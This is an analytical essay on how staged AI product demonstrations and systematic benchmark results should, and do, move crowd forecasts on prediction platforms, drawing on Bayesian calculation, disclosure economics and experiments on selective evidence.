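# Staged AI demonstrations and systematic capability evidence: what moves crowd forecasts

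## What counts as a staged demonstration, and how platforms record a reaction

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually introduce a new one with their own demonstration, such as a video, a stage performance or a page of sample results, before outsiders test it. In December 2023, Google introduced its new AI model Gemini with a video in which a person talks to the system while showing it objects, and the system answers at once. The BBC reported in *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* that Google had given the model still images and typed questions, so the conversation in the video never took place. The video had 1.6 million views by the time of the report.

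Some of the people who watch such videos also publish forecasts about AI on websites such as Metaculus and Manifold, which ask the public how likely an event is and combine the answers into one running forecast. There is little direct evidence on whether a demonstration like Google's moves these forecasts further than it should, or whether the crowds respond more soberly to ordinary test results. Part of the difficulty is defining how far a forecast should move.

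### How a maker stages a demonstration

In a staged demonstration, the maker of an AI system controls the task, the attempts that viewers see, the editing or the human help. The output can still be real. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its chatbot Bard, called the Gemini video "completely real" and said that all its prompts and responses were real. Even if she was right, the video would still be staged by this definition.

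Cherry-picking is showing the best of several attempts without saying how many there were. A viewer who sees one good answer cannot tell whether the system gives it nine times in ten or once in fifty. TechCrunch called the typed prompts behind the Gemini video "carefully tuned" and "clearly selected".

A maker can also cut out the delays. TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* quotes the video's description, in which Google says it reduced the wait before each answer and shortened the answers. Speed matters because a system that needs half a minute to reply can still caption photographs but cannot hold a conversation.

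Replacing the real inputs is more serious, because the system then does a different and often easier task than the one shown on screen. For example, it may answer a typed question about a photograph when the demonstration shows it following speech and moving pictures. Hidden human help is similar. A person steers the system, corrects its mistakes or adds a hint to the prompt, while the audience credits the system with the whole performance.

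Even if a clip is uncut, shows the first attempt and involved no human help, the company may still have picked the one kind of task that its system handles well. A journalist can't discover this by asking how the video was made, because the company can truthfully say that it just recorded the screen.

A cherry-picked demonstration still shows that the system can do the task at least once, but it is weaker evidence that the system succeeds in most attempts. Replaced inputs or hidden help can undermine both claims.

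Unlike a staged demonstration, a benchmark is a set of tasks fixed in advance, with a rule for scoring the answers, and every attempt counts. The result is a rate, such as 62 of 100 problems solved. Results of this kind are systematic capability evidence. In an independent test, people who do not work for the system's maker design and run the evaluation. Benchmarks and independent tests often overlap, but a company can run a benchmark on its own system and publish only the flattering scores, and an outsider can test a new product on five improvised questions.

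Systematic evidence is also easier to turn into a forecast. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recall in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Chess ratings reflect losses as well as wins, so they provided a trend to extend, which a collection of the programs' most brilliant games could not have done.

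### What it takes to move the number

Manifold is a play-money market where people trade in mana, a currency they cannot exchange for cash. New users get 1,000 mana free, according to Manifold. On a yes-or-no question, a "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens and a "no" share pays one if it does not, so the price of a yes share serves as the crowd's probability. Trades go first to users' standing offers, then to an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both kinds of share.

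*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the program's pricing rule for a market that opens at 50%. If the pool holds *y* yes shares and *n* no shares, the price of yes is *n*/(*n* + *y*), and every trade must leave the product *y* × *n* unchanged. A trader who spends 100 mana on yes in effect adds 100 shares of each kind to the pool, then takes out yes shares until the product returns to its original value. This leaves fewer yes shares in the pool, which raises the price. With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, it takes about 106 mana to push the price from 50% to 55%. With 100 of each, it takes about 11, so one user excited by a video can move the price that far.

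Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long such a push lasts on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly pushed each market's price up by five points, pushed it down by five, or left it alone. No push cost more than 200 mana, which was two dollars at the rate Manifold then used for charitable donations. The pushes carried no information, but they opened a ten-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty. Based on their model, one possible reason is that traders who treat the price itself as evidence have less cause to push it back. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could consult a second forecast, 47% of the push wore off within a week, compared with 23% in other markets, though that difference is only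 weakly significant.

A jump on Manifold may reflect news or one person's enthusiasm, even if it lasts a month.

Metaculus forecasters type in probabilities instead of trading shares at a price, and the site combines these into a community prediction for each question. The community prediction is a median of each person's latest forecast, with more weight on newer forecasts. The weight grows with e^√*n*, where *n* is the forecast's place in line from oldest to newest. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest dozen forecasts carry about half of the weight. One enthusiastic forecaster therefore barely moves the community prediction, and a big move means that ten or more people revised their views in the same direction.

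The community prediction can also move because forecasters leave. Metaculus gives the example of three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20%, whose median is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Under the current default rules, the site automatically withdraws a forecast once a tenth of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. It also hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so when someone writes a question in response to a launch, the public can't see the first reaction as it happens.

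People on Polymarket trade with each other using real money. The site displays a probability equal to the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. In Polymarket's example, the highest offer to buy is $0.34 and the lowest offer to sell is $0.40, so the site shows 37%. If that buyer cancels and the next best offer is $0.31, the displayed probability falls to 35.5% without any trade. When the gap exceeds ten cents, the site shows the last trade price instead. Large orders can shift the price a lot in a market with few offers.

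A ten-point move also doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares prices with outcomes on Polymarket and on Kalshi, another real-money exchange, reports that how accurate prices are as probabilities depends on the subject, the time left and the size of trades. Prices on political questions, for example, are often too close to 50%. Anyone comparing two platforms' reactions to the same launch has to allow for these differences.

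### The rules that settle the question

Every forecast applies to the exact wording of its question. The resolution criteria are the written rules for how the question is settled, and Metaculus likens them to a legal contract.

In early 2023, a Manifold market asked whether GPT-4, which OpenAI was about to release, would solve the "Monty Fall" problem. In the original Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and the contestant does better to switch. In Monty Fall, the host stumbles and opens the door by accident, so switching makes no difference. A system that has only learned the famous answer will get it wrong. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, by a Manifold employee, reports that the price climbed about as steadily as any on the site, partly because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had answered correctly in its "precise" mode, and that the market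 then "failed in spectacular fashion".

It was unclear whether GPT-4 had failed. One commenter under the post mentioned reports of no correct answers in seven tries, and none in ten. Another got the right answer every time by asking the model whether it was sure and counting the second reply. Whether "GPT-4 solves Monty Fall" is true therefore depends on the number of tries, the settings, and whether a follow-up question is allowed, so the rules must specify all three.

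How much a demonstration should move a forecast depends on the question's resolution rules. If the rules ask for one public success, a cherry-picked video may nearly settle the question, and a large jump in the forecast is reasonable. If they require 90% on a benchmark, the same video should move the forecast much less. The platforms also differ in who applies the rules. On Metaculus, only administrators resolve questions, and they can annul one if its wording proves unworkable. On Manifold, the user who wrote the question normally resolves it, so traders must also predict that person's judgement.

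### When a move is too large

Overweighting means moving a forecast further than the evidence justifies, so that part of the move later reverses, on average across many forecasts.

A forecaster who has made full use of the evidence cannot expect her forecast to rise or fall, because if she did, she should change it now. Her forecast today must therefore equal the average of the forecasts she might hold later, which makes her series of forecasts a martingale. To test whether a crowd weighs demonstrations correctly, one can compare its forecasts just before a demonstration, just after it, and some months later. If it does, the later change averages zero over many demonstrations, however big the first jump was. If the crowd overweights them, the later change tends to go in the opposite direction to the jump. A crowd that rises ten points on average and then falls back four has overweighted the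 demonstrations by four points.

A large move therefore doesn't show by itself that the crowd overreacted, since some demonstrations deserve one, and a single reversal shows almost nothing either. A sample also has to include demonstrations that held up, not only the famous embarrassments. Suppose a question stands at 20% before a demonstration and 35% after it. Forecasters think there is a one in four chance of a correction, meaning later information that the maker edited or selected the showing or had people help with it. They would return to 20% after a correction and otherwise drift up to 40%. The average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 35%, so the forecasters have made no mistake. Yet a researcher who collected only the corrected demonstrations would see the whole jump vanish every time and conclude that the crowd was gullible.

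Time causes a similar confusion. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that on a question like "will this happen by that date?" a good forecast usually falls as the date approaches, with a small chance of a sudden jump. The forecast only has to stay level on average. A slow decline in the months after a launch may therefore reflect only the approaching deadline, and a study that drops the questions already resolved "yes" will be left with only declines.

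*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale idea to test whether people update rationally, without judging how strong the evidence was. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. A forecast that goes from 30% to 50% and back to 30% has a movement of 0.08 but no reduction in uncertainty. Anyone may do that once, but someone who does it habitually is overreacting. Among more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than rational updating would produce. On Betfair, a real-money betting exchange, movement in sports prices roughly matched the rational level on average.

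A simpler test is probably better for demonstrations. The movement test detects a habit of sliding back toward 50% and can miss other mistakes. Augenblick and Rabin think that when people overreact and correct themselves in the next period, checking whether successive changes tend to have opposite signs is likely more powerful. That check requires choosing how long to wait, and the Manifold experiment suggests that a week is too short. The experiment also shows that random trades partly reverse on their own, so a reversal after a launch could be due to noise even if forecasters hadn't misjudged the demonstration.

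Real-money markets may overweight some evidence. The blog Astral Codex Ten sets out the usual argument against this, which is that anyone who notices a predictable error can profit by betting against it, and the bet removes the error. The argument is good but not conclusive. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, examined over five million transactions in a sports prediction market, along with prices of stock-index options. They found that prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. Questions about AI can run for years, so this evidence gives more reason to suspect overreaction in them than in questions close to resolving.

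### Three crowds

Talk of how "people" reacted to a demonstration usually runs together three groups with quite different reasons to be careful.

Social media users face no penalty for being wrong. Views and shares measure attention, and people may share a video because they find it astonishing or because they find it absurd. Comments and trades differ even when they appear on the same page. *The Conversation Turns First* (Sultan, 2026) compared the two in 79 non-political Polymarket markets. In markets whose price had recently been moving, the amount of commenting predicted a burst of trading within 18 hours nearly as well as the trading record did. Commenters had also turned against the favourite before a change of favourite in 23 of 27 markets, but adding their opinions to the trading data did not clearly improve forecasts of any particular change. A large response to a launch is therefore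 weak evidence that anyone's forecast has moved far.

Forecasters on platforms have a track record to protect. Metaculus users stake no money, but the site scores every forecast, and accurate forecasters can earn a place on a leaderboard and sometimes a cash prize, as Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. Manifold had about 10,000 active users at the end of 2023, when its rewards were reputation and the right to convert winnings into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an informal survey in which most Manifold users lived in the United States and were interested in or aligned with the "rationalist" movement, a community focused on probability and AI, so they were not typical viewers of a product video. Polymarket's traders also belong in this group, although they stake money, because they too bet on written questions with definite answers.

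Unlike a forecasting question, a share has no resolution criteria, and its price depends on what a company will earn, which is only loosely connected with what its AI system can do. An investor may be certain that a video is staged and still buy the shares because she expects it to impress customers or other investors. If the price later falls back, she may have misjudged the customers even though she was right about the system.

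## What a hand-picked success tells a forecaster

A crowd has overweighted a demonstration if its forecast moved further than a careful forecaster's would have. For a clip of an AI system completing a task, a short calculation shows how far a careful forecaster would move. The result depends mainly on how many times the makers tried, which they seldom publish.

### The best of *k* attempts

Suppose a system completes a task with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. It fails all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a maker who records *k* attempts and shows the best one has a success to show with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

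A forecaster might think a system is equally likely to be good, succeeding 75% of the time, or poor, succeeding 15% of the time. By Bayes' rule, when she sees a clip of a success, she should multiply her odds that the system is good by the clip's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clip is if the system is good than if it is poor.

If the maker tried once, the ratio is 0.75/0.15, or 5, and her forecast rises from 50% to 83%. If the maker tried twenty times, a good system is almost certain to succeed at least once, but a poor one has a 96.1% chance of doing the same. The ratio is then 1/0.961, or about 1.04, and her forecast should barely move.

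| Attempts behind the clip | Chance that a good system supplies a success | Chance that a poor system does | Likelihood ratio | A 50% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 2 | 94% | 28% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 80% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 96% | 1.04 | 51% |

A clip of a successful demonstration loses much of its value to a forecaster if it was picked from two attempts, and most of it if it was picked from five, although a film crew would hardly consider five takes cheating.

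Suppose outsiders then test the system twenty times, count every attempt and record three successes. (One outside team reported the same tally, over twenty different tasks, for the AI programmer Devin.) Each success favours the good system by a factor of 5, and each failure favours the poor one by 0.85/0.25, or 3.4. The three successes together favour the good system by a factor of 125, and the seventeen failures favour the poor one by about 1.1 billion, so the test as a whole favours the poor system by roughly 8.7 million to one. With recordings of the same twenty attempts, the maker could have published only one success, and that clip would have moved the forecaster very slightly toward the good system.

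Nobody should hold odds of millions to one after twenty attempts. If there is one chance in a thousand that the testers set the system up so badly that even a good one would have succeeded only three times, the test can't favour the poor system by much more than a thousand to one. That is still far stronger evidence than any clip can give that the system is good.

### When nobody knows the number of attempts

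Viewers usually have to guess *k*, the number of attempts. If a forecaster thinks one attempt and twenty are equally likely, a good system produces at least one success with probability (0.75 + 1)/2, or 87.5%, and a poor one with probability (0.15 + 0.961)/2, or 55.6%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so her 50% forecast that the system is good should rise to about 61%.

If she later learns that the maker tried twenty times, she should go back to 51%, losing ten of the eleven points she had added, though adding them was not a mistake. If she learns instead that the maker tried only once, she should rise to 83%. After seeing the clip, she should think there is a 69% chance that the maker tried twenty times, because twenty attempts produce a success more often than one does. She therefore has a 69% chance of dropping about ten points and a 31% chance of gaining about twenty-two, so her expected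 change is zero. Even if a crowd weighed every such clip perfectly, its forecasts would fall more than twice as often as they rose when the number of attempts became known.

A forecaster who treats every clip as a single honest attempt jumps to 83% but ends up, on average, at 61%, so she has overweighted the clip by 22 points. If she assigns even a 10% chance that the clip was picked from twenty attempts, she should move only to 77%.

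The meaning of a disclosed number of attempts also depends on how the maker decided when to stop. The calculation above assumes that the maker planned twenty attempts whatever happened. A viewer who hears "we chose the best of twenty" still doesn't know how many succeeded, which leaves her near 51%. But "it took us twenty tries" may mean that the maker kept going until something worked. If the twentieth attempt was the first success, the viewer has learned about nineteen failures and should be almost certain that the system is poor.

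### The maker also picks the task

Real systems' success rates vary from task to task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They ran one strong agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, ten times on each task in the OSWorld benchmark. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%.

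Those figures don't fit a single *p*. In a separate set of three runs, the agent's average success rate was about 58%. If it had that rate on every task, it would succeed at least once in ten runs on practically all of them, and in all ten runs on fewer than one task in a hundred. The figures describe an agent that reliably does about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a fifth, and is erratic on the rest.

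A maker can film one of the third of tasks that the agent does reliably in one honest take, but the clip is weak evidence about the other tasks. If the maker instead films any task on which the agent succeeded at least once in ten tries, the chance that the agent would do the filmed task every time is 36/78, or about 46%.

The same study suggests how much a maker gains by controlling the instructions or supplying help. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that the GPT-5 agent completed three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. For Kimi 2.5, they simulated a user who explained what had gone wrong after each failure and let the agent try again, up to five times. Its average success rate rose from 51% to 73%. A viewer who saw only the final runs would credit the system with the whole 73%, including the gain from this help.

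### Existence claims and reliability claims

An existence claim is that a system can do something at least once, and a reliability claim is that it does so in most attempts. One genuine success proves the existence claim, however many attempts it took. A system that succeeds in 15% of attempts is about 49 times as likely to produce at least one success in twenty attempts as a system that succeeds once in a thousand, so a successful clip picked from twenty attempts is strong evidence against the weaker system. But as the table shows, the same clip hardly helps distinguish a 15% success rate from a 75% one.

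Showing only successes also hides how well a system copes with ordinary faults. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for AI agents, made the agents' calls to outside services fail or stall at random, up to 60% of the time. The share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three runs hardly changed, but the share they completed in all three runs dropped sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, the gap between the two shares grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points. A company that showed the best of three runs would have had nearly as many successful clips with the faults as without them.

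A surprising new ability seems to be only weak evidence of better reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. They measured whether agents behave the same way on repeated runs, cope with changed conditions and give confidence estimates that match their results. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but these qualities improved only a little.

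But they define reliability a little differently from a forecaster. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for a system that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The good system above would score 0.25 and the poor one 0.49. To predict whether a system will work in most attempts, a forecaster needs the success rate itself.

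A reconstructed interaction like Google's Gemini video may not show that the system can do the task on screen, because the footage could exist even if it can't. This limits what any video can prove to a viewer who can't rule out reconstruction. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that a system can hold a live spoken conversation about what it sees, and thinks a maker whose system couldn't would still produce such a video one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is then at most 10, which raises her estimate to at most about 34%. Letting strangers use the system will take her further, but better footage won't.

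### When a demonstration should outweigh a benchmark

Benchmarks don't always deserve more weight than demonstrations. If a forecasting question requires only one success, a verified success settles it. A benchmark can also be too small, or run with too few resources, to detect a rare ability. For example, a system that solves 3% of problems of a certain kind has about a 5% chance of solving none in a sample of 100.

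Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a benchmark from some of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. But the mathematician Thomas Bloom, whom Epoch AI consulted, roughly estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. A forecaster who looked only at the four systems that solved none would have badly underestimated what AI could do with more attempts, more money or a well-chosen problem.

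A forecaster should trust hand-picked proofs because selection can't make a false proof true. Epoch AI points out that a computer can check any proof written in the programming language Lean, as long as the problem has been translated correctly. Viewers can't check an edited video this way.

The same successes are poor evidence for questions about rates. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that people announce AI's successes and not its failures. Epoch AI calls the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and adds that makers often don't reveal how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. Some data on attempts does exist. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of attempts, by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, in which AI succeeded on one to two percent. The article appeared just after Tao had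 called a new proof, made with GPT-5.2 Pro, perhaps the clearest case yet of AI solving an open problem. That proof helps a forecaster judge whether AI can solve such problems, but not how often it will.

A low success rate matters more when failures do more harm. A mathematician can throw away ninety-eight bad proofs and publish the other two, but a company cannot discard a run in which its agent deletes the company's database, as happened in a 2025 accident that Rabanser and colleagues cite. A demonstration is therefore much stronger evidence for a forecast about a theorem than for one about businesses replacing staff with agents.

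### What a maker's silence means

So far the forecaster has guessed at what the maker left out. Two economists argued in 1981 that she can do better, because the omission is itself informative.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and a hundred apples and that the seller knows the exact number. He may keep quiet or be vague, but he may not lie. If he promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If he leaves the label blank, they should conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with anything in the box therefore does best to state the true number.

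The same argument applies to the number of attempts. A maker whose system succeeded on its only attempt would want to announce that. Viewers would then conclude that a silent maker had tried at least twice, so a maker who had tried twice would announce that too, and so on. In the end, viewers would assume that a silent maker had made the largest plausible number of attempts. On this reasoning, the forecaster who gave even odds to one attempt and twenty should have assumed twenty and stayed at 51%.

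Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them. Buyers treat whatever he withholds as unfavourable, so he withholds nothing that matters. If buyers have time for only a few items, he shows the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst item they saw. A company choosing clips for an AI launch video is in a similar position to this salesman, and a sensible viewer would reason as the buyers do.

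Both versions need the strong assumptions that sellers tell the truth, buyers can check what they say at no cost, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Milgrom states that his buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping that assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way that buyers cannot check, but left this to others.

This assumption fails for AI demonstrations. Gao (2022) observes in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. A viewer may be able to confirm that a clip is unedited, but she can't confirm that no other recordings exist. A maker with nineteen discarded failures can also write "first take" under a video, so the label is weak evidence, and an honest maker gains little by using it.

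In Gao's model, a sender with a lot of mediocre data can drop the bad observations until the rest looks like the complete data of someone with a better product. Viewers know this and discount everything they see. Senders with good products and little data lose from the discount, while senders with poor products and plenty of data gain. The same happens in the clip example. The maker of the good system, who tried once, gets a forecast of 61% instead of the 83% it would get if viewers knew all the facts. The maker of the poor system, who tried twenty times, also gets 61%, instead of the 51% it would get if viewers knew about the twenty tries.

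Silence is also ambiguous when the maker may have no evidence to disclose. Gao credits this point to Dye (1985) and to Jung and Kwon (1988), who showed that if buyers aren't sure a seller has any evidence, sellers with bad evidence can hide among those with none. This is usually the case with benchmark scores, since a company that launches a product without them may have run the tests and disliked the results, or may never have run them.

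A real success can lower the forecaster's estimate overall if the company doesn't publish the test results one would expect alongside it. Suppose a company with a good system publishes its scores if it has them, and a company with a poor system never does. If she thinks there is an even chance that this company ran the tests, silence is twice as likely from a poor system as from a good one, so she should halve her odds that the system is good. That takes her from 61% after the clip to 44%, which is lower than before the launch. If she is 90% sure that the company ran the tests, she should go down to about 14%.

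How much a company's silence about test results counts therefore depends on how likely it is to have run the tests. A large laboratory almost certainly tests its systems before launch, while a start-up with ten employees may not have. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a later review that opens with an investor watching a firm's impressive technology demonstration, considers what happens when testing and reporting cost money, which gives a seller an innocent reason to say less. Viewers may not reason this way, however. In one laboratory game, reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, the people judging the evidence departed significantly from the theory.

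### Selection can sometimes help

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that the best of several attempts can be at least as good evidence as a randomly chosen one when the viewer knows how many attempts the maker chose from and the results vary in degree. In the paper's model, a researcher collects several observations and reports the most favourable, and an evaluator uses the reported evidence to decide whether to approve something.

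If the quality of an image generator's pictures is normally distributed, the best of twenty varies only about half as much from batch to batch as a single random picture does. The best picture is usually well above the generator's average, but a viewer who knows it was chosen from twenty can subtract the difference. Comparing the best of twenty from two generators therefore shows the gap in quality between them about twice as clearly as comparing one random picture from each.

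How selection affects the evidence depends on how results vary between attempts. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a minimum value, selection makes the evidence worse. A result below the better system's minimum could only come from the worse system, and choosing the best attempt hides such results. If results follow a Gumbel distribution, selection makes no difference.

Hand-picking harms forecasters when clips show only success or failure, because the maker leaves out the failures that would reveal a poor system. Di Tillio and Ottaviani, in *Persuasion bias in science*, similarly find that selective reporting of yes-or-no results leaves the evaluator worse off, provided that approving a bad treatment does enough harm.

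The benefit also shrinks when the viewer doesn't know how many attempts were made. Di Tillio and colleagues find that this uncertainty tends to hurt the evaluator, although she often still does better than with a random attempt if results are normally distributed and one or two attempts are equally likely. AI demonstrations are a much harder case, because an image generator can easily make a thousand pictures. The best of twenty lies nearly two standard deviations above the average, so a viewer who doesn't know whether there was one attempt or twenty can't tell a lucky pick from a much better generator. A company that publishes one impressive picture gives much more useful evidence if it also states that the picture came from a batch of twenty.

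The model also helps explain why makers would select their best results even if viewers expect it. Once viewers discount every result as the best of many, a maker who shows a typical attempt gets the same discount and looks worse than it is, so each maker has to select to keep up. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a rat race, and it suggests that a forecaster should assume heavy selection even from makers she thinks are honest.

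### First steps

Forecasters often care less about the task in the clip than about what it implies for harder ones. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) warns against assuming that every improvement in computer programs is a step on a continuous path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

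Mitchell's examples include the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3, both of which people described as steps toward something much larger. She also recalls that in 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple learning machine, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. More recently, several car makers promised self-driving cars by 2020, and Mitchell, writing in 2021, listed a run of such forecasts that had all failed.

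A forecaster who treats a clip of one task as if it were a clip of another is using the wrong likelihood ratio. A success at chess is strong evidence about chess, but it is evidence about household chores only if the two abilities tend to develop together, which needs a separate argument.

Yet some early successes did point to bigger ones. Scientific American reported that in the months after October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column. Mostly, the tools searched the literature and found solutions that someone had already published, but in at least two cases a model produced an original and valid proof with little human input. A sceptic could reasonably have doubted that these results would lead to harder ones. By about May 2026, Physics World reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, after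 an amateur, Liam Price, simply pasted in the question. That same month, OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

A case chosen afterwards because it worked out is itself a hand-picked success, so it can't show that first steps usually lead somewhere, but it does show that the fallacy is no reason to ignore them. The Erdős successes were of one kind, on a public list of problems, and a forecaster could watch them become harder over time. That is closer to the chess ratings that Russell and Norvig extrapolated than to an inference from chess to common sense. The perceptron is a more awkward example for both sides. Mitchell describes it as a rudimentary precursor of the neural networks behind modern AI, so the reporters of 1958 were looking at a real first step, but anyone who had bet on a talking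 machine by 1970 would have lost.

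## Experiments on vivid examples, selected evidence and corrections

A careful forecaster gives a demo clip less weight because she can't see the other attempts. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people do this, usually one step of the reasoning at a time, and mostly on paid volunteers who answer online questions about coloured balls, product reviews or imaginary companies. Forecasters on Metaculus or Manifold choose to take part, pick their own questions and build up a track record, so they may not make the same mistakes. But in many of the experiments the researchers can calculate the right answer, which nobody can do on the day a company launches an AI system.

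### Vividness and memory

A crowd might overrate a demonstration simply because videos are more vivid than tables of test scores. In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid, concrete information influences people's judgements more than abstract information does.

Later experiments mostly failed to confirm this. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed them in 1982 and found little sign that vivid presentation makes information more persuasive. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, noted that vividness often has no effect on attitudes and can make them either more or less favourable. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled earlier experiments to try to measure the effect. Much of this work measures attitudes rather than probabilities, so it doesn't settle how far a forecast would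 move. But it gives no strong reason to expect an overreaction just because the evidence comes as a video.

A single example can mislead people even if its vividness does not. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett showed people a videotaped interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or inhumane. They told some viewers that he was typical of prison guards, told others that he was highly atypical, and told the rest nothing about how typical he was. Viewers' opinions of prison guards in general shifted toward the guard they had seen, and the warning that he was atypical made little difference. Viewers may likewise ignore a company's label saying that its clip is the "best of twenty". However, forecasters read one another's objections in the comments, which the viewers in the study could not do.

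The best evidence that examples influence people for longer than numbers comes from an experiment on memory. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) asked 985 people to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. For one product, each participant saw a statistic, such as 4 positive reviews out of 13. For another, they saw a story, which was one randomly chosen review with a few sentences about the reviewer's experience, such as stale fish and a rude waiter. Participants gave estimates immediately and again the next day, and accurate answers improved their chance of winning $30.

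At first the statistics moved estimates slightly more than the stories did, by 20.6 percentage points against 18.3. Both shifts were close to what Bayes' rule implies. A day later, the effect of the statistics had shrunk to 5.6 points and that of the stories to 12.3. About 61% of participants could still say that they had read a story and whether it was positive or negative, but only 27% could do the same for a statistic, and 7% remembered the figures.

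Neither effect should have shrunk overnight, since nobody had learned anything new. The stories therefore also ended up with too little weight, and they influenced beliefs more than the statistics only because people forgot the statistics faster. If the same thing happens with AI, a crowd could give demonstrations more weight than benchmarks without ever overweighting a demonstration.

Graeber and colleagues trace the forgetting mainly to interference, in which similar memories get in each other's way. The gap between stories and statistics widened as they raised the number of products from one to three to six. Stories that resembled each other also lost their effect faster. Interference probably makes benchmark scores very easy to forget, because a typical launch comes with a dozen percentages that look much like those from the previous launch. In another treatment, the researchers asked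 people who had seen a statistic to imagine a typical review to go with it. This did not increase the statistic's influence at first, but it did a day later.

Forecasters on a platform are well protected against forgetting. They can look up a benchmark score in a few seconds, and their forecasts stay on record even if they forget the reasons for them. Diligent forecasters would also write the information down, but the researchers excluded participants who admitted doing so. Memory matters more when someone returns to a question months later and updates the forecast in a hurry. Such returns are common on Metaculus because it withdraws old forecasts.

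### Evidence that viewers never see

Overlooking the attempts that a maker never published is a bigger mistake than forgetting a test score. The disclosure argument holds that viewers should assume the worst about anything a maker leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this argument with a simple game in which a sender decides whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and they withheld information more often when they expected receivers to be too trusting.

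The receivers were too trusting when they got no repeated feedback. This matters for forecasters because the feedback a Metaculus user gets usually arrives months or years later, concerns the outcome of the question, and seldom includes how many failed recordings the company threw away. Someone who has followed twenty launches and read the corrections afterwards has had something like the repeated feedback in the game, unlike a newcomer drawn in by a viral video.

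Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) examines why people neglect missing evidence. Participants estimated an average from a sample that left out some of the numbers in a predictable way. A substantial fraction averaged only the numbers in front of them. For many, the missing numbers did not come to mind, and the mistake was more common when the problem took more computation.

In the earlier clip example, the same mistake takes a viewer to 83% when she should have stopped at about 61%.

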